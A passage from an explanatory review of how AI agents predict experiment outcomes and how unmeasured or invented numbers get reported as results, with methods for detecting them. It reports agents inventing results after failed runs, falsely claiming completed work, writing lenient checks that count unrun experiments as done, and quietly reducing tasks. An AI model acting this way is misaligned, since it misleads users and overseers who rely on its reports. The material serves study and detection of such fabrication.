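Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. They used 23 tasks: 10 on reproducing published research, 10 difficult science questions and 3 on using a computer terminal. For each agent, they took the session in which it had done the task and asked for the time twice under each of five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could use |
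|---|---|
| Oracle | The session, its usual tools and a tool that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | The session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A rebuilt transcript of the session, without tools |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other signs of time or the model's encrypted reasoning |

With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' answers were almost exact. They changed little across the next three conditions, even when the agents had no tools. This is because an agent could work out the elapsed time from the transcripts, which are full of file time stamps, log dates and records of how many seconds a command took.

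When the researchers removed this evidence, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from the science questions. Without those, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The agents could therefore still judge roughly how long the other tasks had taken, perhaps from the amount of work in the transcript.

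In the scrubbed condition, Astra at first gave no time estimate in 29 of its 46 replies and Fable in 8, while Sol always gave one. Sol also had the largest overall error. When an agent gave no number, the researchers asked once more for a best estimate. The error figures include these second answers, so they don't show that Astra initially left most of its answers blank.

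## How well do models predict experiments in other sciences?

An agent that estimates a classifier's accuracy can read the code and may have memorized published scores for similar networks. For a chemical reaction or a survey experiment, it usually has only a written description. As with machine-learning experiments, its apparent accuracy depends heavily on the type of question.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

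In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned recent studies into 405 prediction tasks. Half the tasks come from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. They cover 33 subfields, from quantum physics to ecology. The researchers used only papers published after March 2025 and switched off web search to keep models from recalling or looking up the results.

Each task describes the experimental setup and the measurements, then asks for the outcome in one of three formats:

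- Multiple choice (40% of tasks) offers three or four options.
- Free-form questions (32%) require a written answer, which another language model grades against criteria that experts wrote.
- Numerical questions (28%) require a value within a range that experts chose to allow for measurement error and natural variation.

Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. Human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, scored about 20% on questions from their own specialities. If each multiple-choice question has one right option, guessing at random on those questions alone would earn 10 to 13% on the whole test, so the weakest models barely beat guessing. Models generally did worst on the numerical questions, which are most like filling in a table of results. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about a year old, and current models would probably score higher.

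Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether models lacked the necessary knowledge. When the prompt included relevant facts that experts had gathered, mostly from earlier papers, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. But when asked about these facts separately, the models knew more than 70% of them. Removing these known facts from the prompt lowered accuracy for nearly every model. The models seem to have had trouble identifying which facts they knew were relevant to a particular experiment.

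Most of the models became less accurate when they wrote their own background notes, so supporting facts that an agent writes before its estimate are not evidence that the estimate is good.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster who is right 20% of the time can still be useful if people can tell which predictions are likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues had models and experts rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

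The experts' top rating can't have covered many questions. If they were right 5% of the time at worst and 20% overall, the share s of questions with the top rating is limited by

0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.20

which gives s ≤ 0.20. A laboratory that relied on the experts would still have to run at least four experiments in five, but it would know which ones.

The models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, but the models' own ratings didn't show which questions were easier for the models.

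Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found much better calibration on a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* but kept the background and methods the same. For example, an altered abstract might say that activity in a brain region decreases when it increases. Models and human experts then had to pick the original from each pair. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were more often right when they were more confident.

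However, the models never wrote a prediction or rated their own confidence. Luo and colleagues calculated both from perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, based on the text before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and used the difference in perplexity as a measure of its confidence.

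Confidence may have been informative in BrainBench and not in SciPredict because BrainBench calculated it from the model's probabilities, while SciPredict used ratings the model wrote down. A model's probabilities can contain information that its written rating leaves out. But an agent's user normally sees only the written rating, and many commercial models don't give access to the probabilities.

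Memorisation probably doesn't explain the BrainBench scores. Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how much a compression program could shrink it. If a text has low perplexity but is hard to compress, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were using information about how the study was done.

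Even so, it's unclear what ability the test measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) used the same benchmark and reports that language models do equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards. A model may recognise a typical neuroscience result from statistical patterns in the text, without reasoning from the methods to the outcome as a scientist would.

### Asking a model to play the participants

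In social science, a model can also simulate an experiment's participants. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) did this for 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the material that one group in the experiment had seen, and the survey question. GPT-4 then estimated that person's answer. They repeated this for many respondents and compared the average answers between groups. If the average rating of a policy was 3.4 among simulated people who read a message and 3.2 among those who did not (made-up figures), the predicted effect would be 0.2.

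The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. Recall of published results can't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower, though still comparable to that of pooled experts, for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once.

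*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared model and expert forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 predicted the order of the effects much more accurately than their sizes. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that it systematically overestimated the sizes, and the economist Steve Bickley, in a commentary on the study, puts the predictions at around twice the real effects. Correlation can't be used to detect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

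The error matters to anyone who uses the predictions to plan a real experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, a comparison of two groups needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

If the model predicts an effect of 0.2, the formula gives 400 people per group. If the real effect is 0.1, the study needs 1,600 per group, and with 400 it has only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that the message doesn't work.

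One possible cause is that simulated people are too alike. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that artificial survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If simulated readers also react to a message more uniformly than real ones, the simulation will overestimate the message's average effect. Smith studied opinions, not the effects of messages, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

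### An auction that GPT-4 could simulate but not predict

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) compared simulating an experiment with predicting its result directly. The researchers had GPT-4 play an auctioneer and three bidders competing for a piece of art. Each bidder had a private budget between $50 and $350, and the researchers ran an auction for each of the 343 combinations of budgets. They left out 80 auctions that reached the maximum conversation length before finishing.

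Auction theory predicts that the price will equal the second-highest budget, because bidding stops once only one person is still willing to bid. With budgets of $100, $200 and $350, the art should sell for about $200. The simulated auctions followed this rule closely. Manning and colleagues then described the auctions to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the prices.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Square root |
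|---|---|---|
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |
| Formula fitted to the other auctions | 725 | $27 |
| GPT-4, given that formula | 1,505 | $39 |
| The average price every time | about 3,900 | $62 |
| GPT-4 alone | 8,628 | $93 |

The fourth row follows from the variance of the simulated prices. GPT-4's direct predictions were less accurate than giving the same answer every time, and they sometimes fell when the second-highest budget rose. Its predictions were much more accurate when it was given the fitted formula, a weighted sum of the bidders' budgets. But they were still less accurate than the formula itself, perhaps because GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes.

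The simulation probably worked because it split the problem into easy steps. Each bidder only had to decide whether the next bid was within its budget, and the bidding then revealed the second-highest budget. To predict the price directly, GPT-4 would have had to apply the textbook rule or work through the bids, which a current model could very likely do. The bidders were also simulated, so the comparison doesn't show how real bidders would behave.

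Manning and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict twelve effects from the auction and three other simulated scenarios: haggling over a mug, a bail hearing and a job interview. It got the direction right for ten of the twelve, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times too large. This average overstates the problem because the ratio becomes very large when the real effect is close to zero. In the job interview, each extra friendly phrase from the interviewer changed the chance of a job offer by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a prediction of two points would be a small error but ten times too large. Without the largest overestimate, the average ratio was 5.3.

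### Why the errors seem to point in opposite directions

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in social science experiments, while the models that Bansal and colleagues tested on machine-learning experiments underestimated large changes. Part of this contrast comes from how researchers measure the error. Opus 5.5's predictions look too cautious on the line that starts from the real changes, which Bansal and colleagues used, but slightly too bold on the line that starts from the predictions. Let r be the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and let k be the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions divided by the spread of the outcomes. The two lines then have the slopes

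predicted change per unit of real change = r × k

real change per unit of predicted change = r / k

"Around twice the real effects" could describe either line, so the table shows both readings. It uses the correlation of 0.85 from the earlier version of the social science study.

| Predictions | r | Predicted per unit of real | Real per unit of predicted | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, machine learning | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
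| GPT-4, social science, if real effects were half the predicted ones | 0.85 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4, social science, if predictions were double the real effects | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

When the line is fitted to estimate real results from predictions, both models overestimated, so they no longer differ in that respect. They still differ in k, which doesn't depend on the choice of line. Opus 5.5's predictions varied slightly less than the real changes, while GPT-4's varied about twice as much as the real effects.

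The remaining difference may come from the information each model had. Opus 5.5 had the measured score of the current program and the exact lines of code that would change, which limit how much the score could plausibly change. GPT-4 had to produce both groups' answers without any real responses to compare them with. Opus 5.5 is also much newer.

Models do not always overestimate effects on people. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini predicted how often people would click on different versions of news headlines, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. *LLMs in the Lab* used ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to simulate experiments on mathematical reasoning and social judgement. All three got the directions of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their sizes, while Perplexity came closest to the human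 data, so the error depends on the model as well as the subject.

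## How do estimates and invented numbers end up reported as results?

An accuracy that was never measured can end up reported as a measurement if an estimate the user asked for is no longer labeled as an estimate, or if an agent makes up a number because a run failed.

### A requested estimate loses its label

Suppose the user wants accuracies for the three image classifiers and rules out training. The agent answers that ResNet-50 will probably reach 79%, EfficientNet-B0 77% and ViT-B/16 76%, "estimated, not run". (These are the made-up figures from the earlier example.) It also writes a data file for other software, with an "accuracy" field for each classifier. The fields accept only numbers, so they hold 79, 77 and 76, and the words "estimated, not run" appear only in the chat.

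A second agent is asked to summarise the results in the file. It has not seen the user's request or the first agent's warning. It writes, "ResNet-50 achieved the highest accuracy (79%), three points ahead of ViT-B/16."

Neither agent disobeyed an instruction. The first labelled its estimates, and the second described the file based on its field names. But the user now has a ranking that appears to come from experiments. In the earlier example that ranking was wrong, because ViT-B/16 would have scored 80.6% and ranked first.

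The closest documented case comes from a study of peer review. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to see how language models behave as reviewers, which required machine-written papers. Running all the experiments would have been too expensive, so their research agent designed each experiment and then predicted its results. They capped every predicted improvement at the one in a human-written paper on the same topic, so that the machine-written papers couldn't gain an advantage by claiming bigger improvements.

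The prompts for the writing model present these predictions as "Experimental Results". The model is told to write a results section in the style of a leading conference, analyze every table in detail, and "do not add any note in the table". The last instruction was probably meant to keep the formatting tidy, but it also rules out labeling the numbers as predictions in the one place where the label would stay with them.

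Li and colleagues describe all this openly, and the papers stayed within the simulation. Three language models acting as reviewers accepted 56% to 71% of the papers with predicted results and 47% to 49% of the human-written ones. But on the 15 pairs where the models had most favoured the machine-written paper, human readers preferred the human-written one in 57% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33%. Nobody asked these readers whether the results were real, and little in a finished paper would have helped them tell.

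In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write machine-learning papers and, to save time, required it to fabricate the experimental results. They state this in the text and in a footnote. The model wrote three papers for each set of references, a reviewing model scored them, and training pushed the writing model towards the highest-scoring paper and away from the lowest. The reviewing model saw only the paper, so this training could reward results for looking convincing but not for being real. No one has tested whether such a model would keep inventing results when asked to run experiments.

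AutoML-Agent measures the model it delivers, but it only predicts results for the plans it rejects. *iML* (2026) calls these predictions "pseudo-analysis". They could still end up reported as results if someone copied them into a comparison table.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A system asks a model for results and runs nothing | "about 79%, estimated, not run" | Documented in several systems |
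| A data field keeps the number and drops the label | accuracy: 79 | Inferred |
| A writing agent receives the number as a result | "Experimental Results: 79" | Documented, but only where the designers intended it |
| The paper states the number as an outcome | "ResNet-50 achieved 79%" | Documented, but only where the designers intended it |
| A reader relies on it | The user drops ViT-B/16 | Inferred |

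The inferred loss of the label is plausible. Usman showed that a rigid form changes what a model writes, and Kuznetsov and colleagues found climate files that had lost the distinction between a simulation and a reconstruction. But nobody has measured how often it happens to an estimated accuracy. The number of hand-offs should matter a good deal. If each hand-off keeps the label with probability q, independently of the others, then

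chance that the label survives n hand-offs = qⁿ

With q at 90%, an estimate that passes through three agents arrives with its label 73% of the time.

### A run fails and the table still needs a number

Now suppose that the user allows training. ResNet-50 finishes at 78.1% and EfficientNet-B0 at 77.4%. ViT-B/16, the largest of the three, runs out of memory and crashes, or is still training when the time budget ends. The template for the final report has three rows, and one cell is empty. The agent can do one of four things:

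- write "not run"
- make up a value, or write a script that generates one
- take a value from somewhere else, such as a short trial run or PyTorch's published 81.072%
- describe the planned training as if it had taken place

All but the first mislead the reader, and researchers have caught agents doing each of them.

In MLR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that agents invented results after a crash. The benchmark's 201 research tasks come from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. Six models wrote ideas and proposals for all of them, but only one agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments in the step-by-step test, and only for ten hand-picked tasks. The often-quoted figure of 80% fabricated or invalid results therefore means 8 tasks out of 10, for one agent that is now well over a year old. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from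 about 44% to 97%.

Chen and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge each piece of work with access to the code and logs, while ten human experts, two per paper, concentrated on the text. The experts caught some invented results because they were implausible. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. The models caught more because they could inspect the code. In one case, a human reviewer thought the reported fit was unrealistically good, and the model judge found the problem in the code. The log showed that the experiment had failed to run and that the agent had simulated the results.

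The researchers also checked complete papers from two systems, MLR-Agent, which they built, and AI Scientist-v2, a successor to the AI Scientist. Two model judges listed suspected problems with their evidence, and human annotators confirmed or rejected each one. More than half of MLR-Agent's ten papers contained faked results, as did almost all of AI Scientist-v2's ten. These counts leave out any problems that both judges missed. The human check was needed because the judges disagreed about which system did sounder work. Gemini gave 5.0 out of 10 to AI Scientist-v2 and 2.0 to MLR-Agent, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

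Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to put completeness before correctness. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that some ideas may have been impossible to test with the available resources, and the agents could not check this in advance.

The instructions may also have contributed. Besides forbidding fake data, they require a script that runs without errors, figures with data points in them, and tables comparing the new method with the baselines, but they don't cover what to write if an experiment can't be run. This resembles Usman's forms with no option for "insufficient evidence". An agent that can't get its experiment to work has to break one of these instructions, and a missing figure is easier to notice than an invented one. Chen and colleagues didn't test a prompt that let the agent report that it couldn't run an experiment, so this is only a guess.

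| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A run crashes | ViT-B/16 runs out of memory | Documented |
| A run reaches its time or cost limit | ViT-B/16 is still training at the deadline | Inferred to have the same effect |
| The agent generates a substitute | A script produces 80.2% | Documented after crashes |
| The paper presents it as measured | "ViT-B/16 reached 80.2%" | Documented |
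| The pressure to fill the cell causes the invention | Three rows, two results | Inferred |

### Wrong numbers from experiments that ran

The first AI Scientist dropped more or less every failed experiment, but its papers still contained wrong numbers, so crashes are not the whole problem.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, a small, working program that recommends films and asked it for ways to save energy. Of twelve ideas, ten of them its own, five failed because the system couldn't fix its coding errors. The other seven ran, and the system wrote a paper about each. Four of these papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, in both the settings and the results. The system's developers had earlier told it to report only what it had observed, which stopped it from inventing whole tables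 but evidently wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

In one of the seven experiments, the numbers came from a real run but were used to support a comparison that the system never made. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains k times, testing on a different part each time. A newer variant, e-fold, aims to save energy by using fewer parts where possible. The system planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code always used 2, and it never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The paper still presented e-fold as the better method, although by design e-fold can only save energy.

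Beel and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong numbers the system invented and how many it copied from the wrong place. They also used only one dataset and one model from 2024. The system's automated reviewer rejected all seven papers for reasons such as the single small dataset, but it missed the flawed results.

### Papers that describe work nobody did

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. They worked with ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to collect fifteen open research problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions a good one had to meet. Each of nine agents then wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers.

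The agents received the original paper with its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including that every number must trace to a log entry. They had no time limit. Six of the problems came with eight H200 processors, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing. A shortage of computing time is therefore unlikely to explain most of what went wrong.

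GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent, graded each paper four times against its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Many papers had several integrity problems at once:

| Integrity problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims completed work | 68 |
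| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains results typed in by hand and presented as computed | 2 |

Half the papers claimed work that the agent hadn't done, but almost none contained the crudest kind of fabrication, a program that prints a number instead of computing it.

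Planned experiments can be missed without a crash. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The program it wrote to check that everything had finished took its list of experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Similarly, if an agent's launch script omits the ViT-B/16 classifier and its checker reads that script, the agent could find two of two runs complete and write that it has trained every classifier in the plan.

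When Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' work records, they found overly lenient checks in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but continued without fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the task without permission. Not all of this was dishonest, since GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, missed several scientific targets, gave up on them and wrote a paper that reported its shortcomings.

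The 114 failures partly reflect strict grading, since a paper fails if it misses a single integrity condition. Requiring only 90% of the conditions would raise the number of passes from 21 to 31, and six of the nine agents would still have none. All 21 passes under the strict rule came from three agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. These three also account for only 7 of the 68 papers that falsely claimed completed work, which suggests that the problem is shrinking in the best models.

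The choice of judge also matters, particularly because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with everyone else's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same conditions. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so the ranking of developers may be fairly reliable, at least on this sample, but the exact number of failures is not.

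### Most unsupported numbers belong to another run

"Numbers contradict the evidence" could mean that an agent made the numbers up or copied them from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, is the first study to separate the two cases for each number, using the benchmark's released files.

The analysis started with the judge's 540 gradings, four for each paper, which contain 2,376 separate verdicts on integrity conditions once the repeats are combined. Among conditions that compare the paper with the work, 52% of those on whether the paper matched the code failed, as did 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. Conditions meant to catch cheating, such as results typed into the code, failed about 1% of the time. Typical failures were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the log had 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the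 agent had run nine.

The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each one, an annotator saw the passage in the paper and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could look through the other files as well. The annotators didn't know what the study's automatic checker had concluded. They removed 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211:

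| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | The files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for another experiment, method, run or statistic |
| Not found | 6 | No file supports the value |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values in the wrong place. The sample contained too many numbers that the checker had already approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. With the same correction, between 69% and 77% of all reported numbers were traceable. These figures imply that only about 4% to 6% of all reported numbers had no source. Even those may not be invented, since some quoted earlier papers and others looked like the results of calculations that weren't saved.

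The misattributed numbers fell into recurring patterns, and each has an easy counterpart in the classifier table.

| Error | In an agent's paper | In the classifier table |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation of 0.0453, reported as an error of 0.045 | The spread between seeds, reported as the gain from a new recipe |
| Wrong method | The baseline's 0.9992, reported for the new method | EfficientNet-B0's 77.4% in ResNet-50's row |
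| Wrong average | One seed's result, reported as the mean of three | ResNet-50's luckiest seed, reported as its average |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 from one version of a model, reported for another | ResNet-50's accuracy under a different recipe |
| Unrelated line | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds, reported as a cost multiplier of 1.57 | A loading time of 78.1 seconds, reported as an accuracy |
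| Setting | A configuration value, reported as a result of 0.1000 | The learning rate, reported as the loss |

The labels look fairly reliable. Two people separately labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 94% of them. However, both belonged to the research team, and the first had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% stayed the same and every change was towards "wrong source", so if anything the study has undercounted misattribution.

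Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that running time had no detectable effect on whether a paper passed the integrity check, once they allowed for which agent wrote it and on which problem. An agent that has worked for hours has more files to confuse, and papers that failed had taken a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 for those that passed. But the difference arose because the slower agents were also less reliable.

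### What a match in the files proves

Searching an agent's files for a reported number fails to catch most unsupported numbers. The search accepted between 87% and 95% of them, because a large collection of result files contains almost any short number somewhere.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares words. For each file entry with the right value, it looks at the words around the number in the paper and the words that name the entry:

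score = shared words / √(words in either × words in the paper's passage)

The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and none of these decoys scores as high. In one paper, "half-chain entropy … 0.8749 bits" matched an entry named for the half-chain entropy in bits, and the checker certified it. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but it failed because the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11.

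The check certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable. A failure to certify is much weaker evidence that a number is untraceable, because 80 of the other 126 were traceable too. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same evidence as an alternative check, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

The checker can still miss a mix-up between similar rows. Suppose the paper's words for a cell are "resnet50, test, accuracy", but the agent has put EfficientNet-B0's 77.4% there. The matching file entry is named "efficientnet, test, accuracy, seed1". The two lists share two words and contain five distinct words between them, and the paper's list has three, so the score is 2/√(5 × 3), or 0.52. That is far above the threshold, so the checker will certify the wrong number unless a decoy also matches. Seven of the 85 certified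 numbers were unsupported.

A more basic limit is that the checker confirms only that a result file contains the number, not how the number got there. An agent whose experiment crashes may write a script that generates plausible accuracies and saves them. Those accuracies would be traceable, even though Chen and colleagues counted such numbers as fabricated. The estimate of 79% in the user's data file would also be traceable, even though no script ran at all.

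This may partly explain the apparent disagreement between MLR-Bench, where invention dominates, and *Beyond fabrication*, where it is rare. It probably isn't the main reason, because the judge in *Into the Unknown* also read the code and found hand-typed results in only two papers. The agents were also a generation or more apart and had different tasks.

*Beyond fabrication* also doesn't refute the finding that half the papers claimed work that the agents hadn't done. Its checker ignores whole numbers because most are counts and years, so it can miss a false claim that a result was "averaged over ten seeds" when the average itself is in the files. It also measures the share of numbers that are unsupported, while the other study counts papers. A paper with sixty traceable results and one control experiment that was never run rightly fails an integrity check, but it adds almost nothing to the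 share of unsupported numbers.

### No audit has followed a requested estimate

All four audits studied agents that were supposed to run experiments. Such an agent breaks the rules if it reports a number without running the experiment, and an auditor can check the number against the logs of the runs that did take place. An agent told to estimate breaks no rule by reporting a number without a run, and its log contains no training runs to check the number against.

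Li et al. and Weng et al. deliberately put unmeasured results into finished papers, so their work can't show how often this happens by accident. No published study appears to have passed labelled estimates through other agents and counted how many were still labelled in the final report.

The rates from the audits can't stand in for that missing figure. Requested estimates might be reported as results less often, because the instruction not to train makes it clear that there are no results, and there is no crash to cover up. But they might also be misreported more often, because the agent has permission to produce unmeasured numbers, every cell contains one, and a later agent looking for support will find a tidy data file.

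Researchers could test this by asking agents for the classifier table without training a classifier, and storing the answers either as bare numbers or as numbers with a label attached. Other agents would then turn the files into reports, and the researchers would count the cells that a reader would take for measurements. Skipping the training would also keep compute costs low.

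## How can a number that was never measured be detected?

A user who sees ResNet-50's accuracy listed as 78% in the classifier table may want to know whether a run produced that number. How well they can check depends on whether they have the code, the run logs, or enough computing time to train the network themselves.

In the earlier example of an estimate that lost its label, the agent trained nothing, and a real run would have given 78.1%. Such a figure is hard to catch, and even a fresh run doesn't expose it:

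| Evidence | What a checker can do | Does it expose the unmeasured 78%? |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Look for impossible or inconsistent numbers | No, because 78% is plausible |
| Text and code | Look for code that trains the network and computes the score | Only if that code is missing or faked |
| Text, code and run logs | Look for the run itself | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| A fresh run | Train the network and compare the scores | No, because 78.1% agrees with it |

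### Signs in the text

Huang, Peng and Qu (*TAB-AUDIT*, 2026) tried to detect invented results from a paper's tables alone. They had GPT-4o write 976 language processing papers with made-up results, and collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on related topics. They then used a language model to compute each table's perplexity twice, once with the numbers hidden and once with only the digits. Invented tables tended to combine conventional headings with unusual digits. A statistical classifier used the gap between the two perplexities along with simpler features, such as how often some entries are the differences between others.

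Given one invented and one human-written paper, the classifier would rate the invented one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. The rate fell to 88.3% for papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not in the classifier's training data. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached 66% on the same measure.

However, all the invented tables came from models and all the real ones from people, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise machine-made tables. It might also flag tables written by an agent that ran its experiments properly.

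### Arithmetic checks on the classifier table

Arithmetic can rule out some numbers. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding errors in psychology papers, gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible.

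Some invented accuracies can be detected because a test set allows only certain scores. The usual ImageNet-1K test uses 50,000 images, so each image changes the accuracy by 0.002 percentage points. A single run can score 78.430% or 78.432%, but not 78.431%. On a test with 1,000 images, a single run couldn't score 78.43% either. An average over several runs can take more values, so the checker has to know how many runs there were.

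Several scores from one test also constrain each other. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) checks whether any set of counts could produce all the reported scores. In its example, a classifier is tested on 1,100 cases, 100 of them positive. The reported accuracy is 0.8464, the sensitivity (the share of positive cases found) is 0.81, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, is 0.4894. A classifier that got 81 positive and 850 negative cases right would produce these scores. If the reported accuracy were 0.8474 instead, no possible counts would produce all three. This kind of test raises no false alarms by chance, but it will raise one if whoever runs it has the wrong number of positive cases.

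Users can check the other columns of the classifier table too. The entries below are made up and come from separate cases.

| Entry | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 for ten kinds of butterfly: 5.3 million parameters | Recompute the last layer | 4.0 million |
| ResNet-50, 100 passes on four V100s: 20 minutes | Divide the arithmetic by the processors' rated speed | At least 1 hour 45 minutes |
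| ViT-B/16: 18 hours of training | Compare the first and last timestamps in the log | 20 minutes apart |

The standard EfficientNet-B0 has 5,288,548 parameters. Its last layer connects 1,280 inputs to 1,000 categories, which takes 1,281,000 parameters including biases. With ten categories, that layer needs 12,810 parameters, so the total falls to 4,020,358. An agent that reports 5.3 million for the ten-category version has probably copied the published count instead of counting the parameters of the network it was supposed to train.

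The limit for ResNet-50 follows from the earlier calculation that 600 passes would take ten and a half hours if the four V100s ran at full speed. Halving the number of pixels per image would roughly halve the limit, but it would still be well over 20 minutes. In the ViT-B/16 case, either the stated time is wrong or the log doesn't cover the whole training run.

These checks take little effort, but passing them is weak evidence that a number was measured, since an agent's guess of "78.4%" passes too. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an example in which a new method scores 58.1, a baseline scores 52.3, and the reported gain is 5.8. The subtraction is correct, but the two scores come from different versions of the test data. The paper recommends comparing the data versions before trying to reproduce the experiment.

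### FabScore compares each claim with the code

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a tool that checks a paper against its code. Hui Chen, the first author, also led MLR-Bench. A coding agent does the work in four steps:

1. It extracts every numerical result and every figure from the paper as a separate claim, such as "Table 1, ResNet-50, accuracy: 78%". It skips settings such as the number of passes.
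2. It reads the code and any stored outputs without running anything, and settles the claims that it can.
3. For the remaining claims, it runs the shortest useful command. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate it with the paper's own code.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | What the agent might find for "ResNet-50: 78%" |
|---|---|
| Verified | A log of the described training run that ends at 78% |
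| Data fabrication | A script that trains on randomly generated images instead of ImageNet |
| Experiment fabrication | A script that sets the accuracy to 0.78 without testing the network |
| Result fabrication | The right script, with a log that ends at 74% |
| No code files | No relevant script, log or output |
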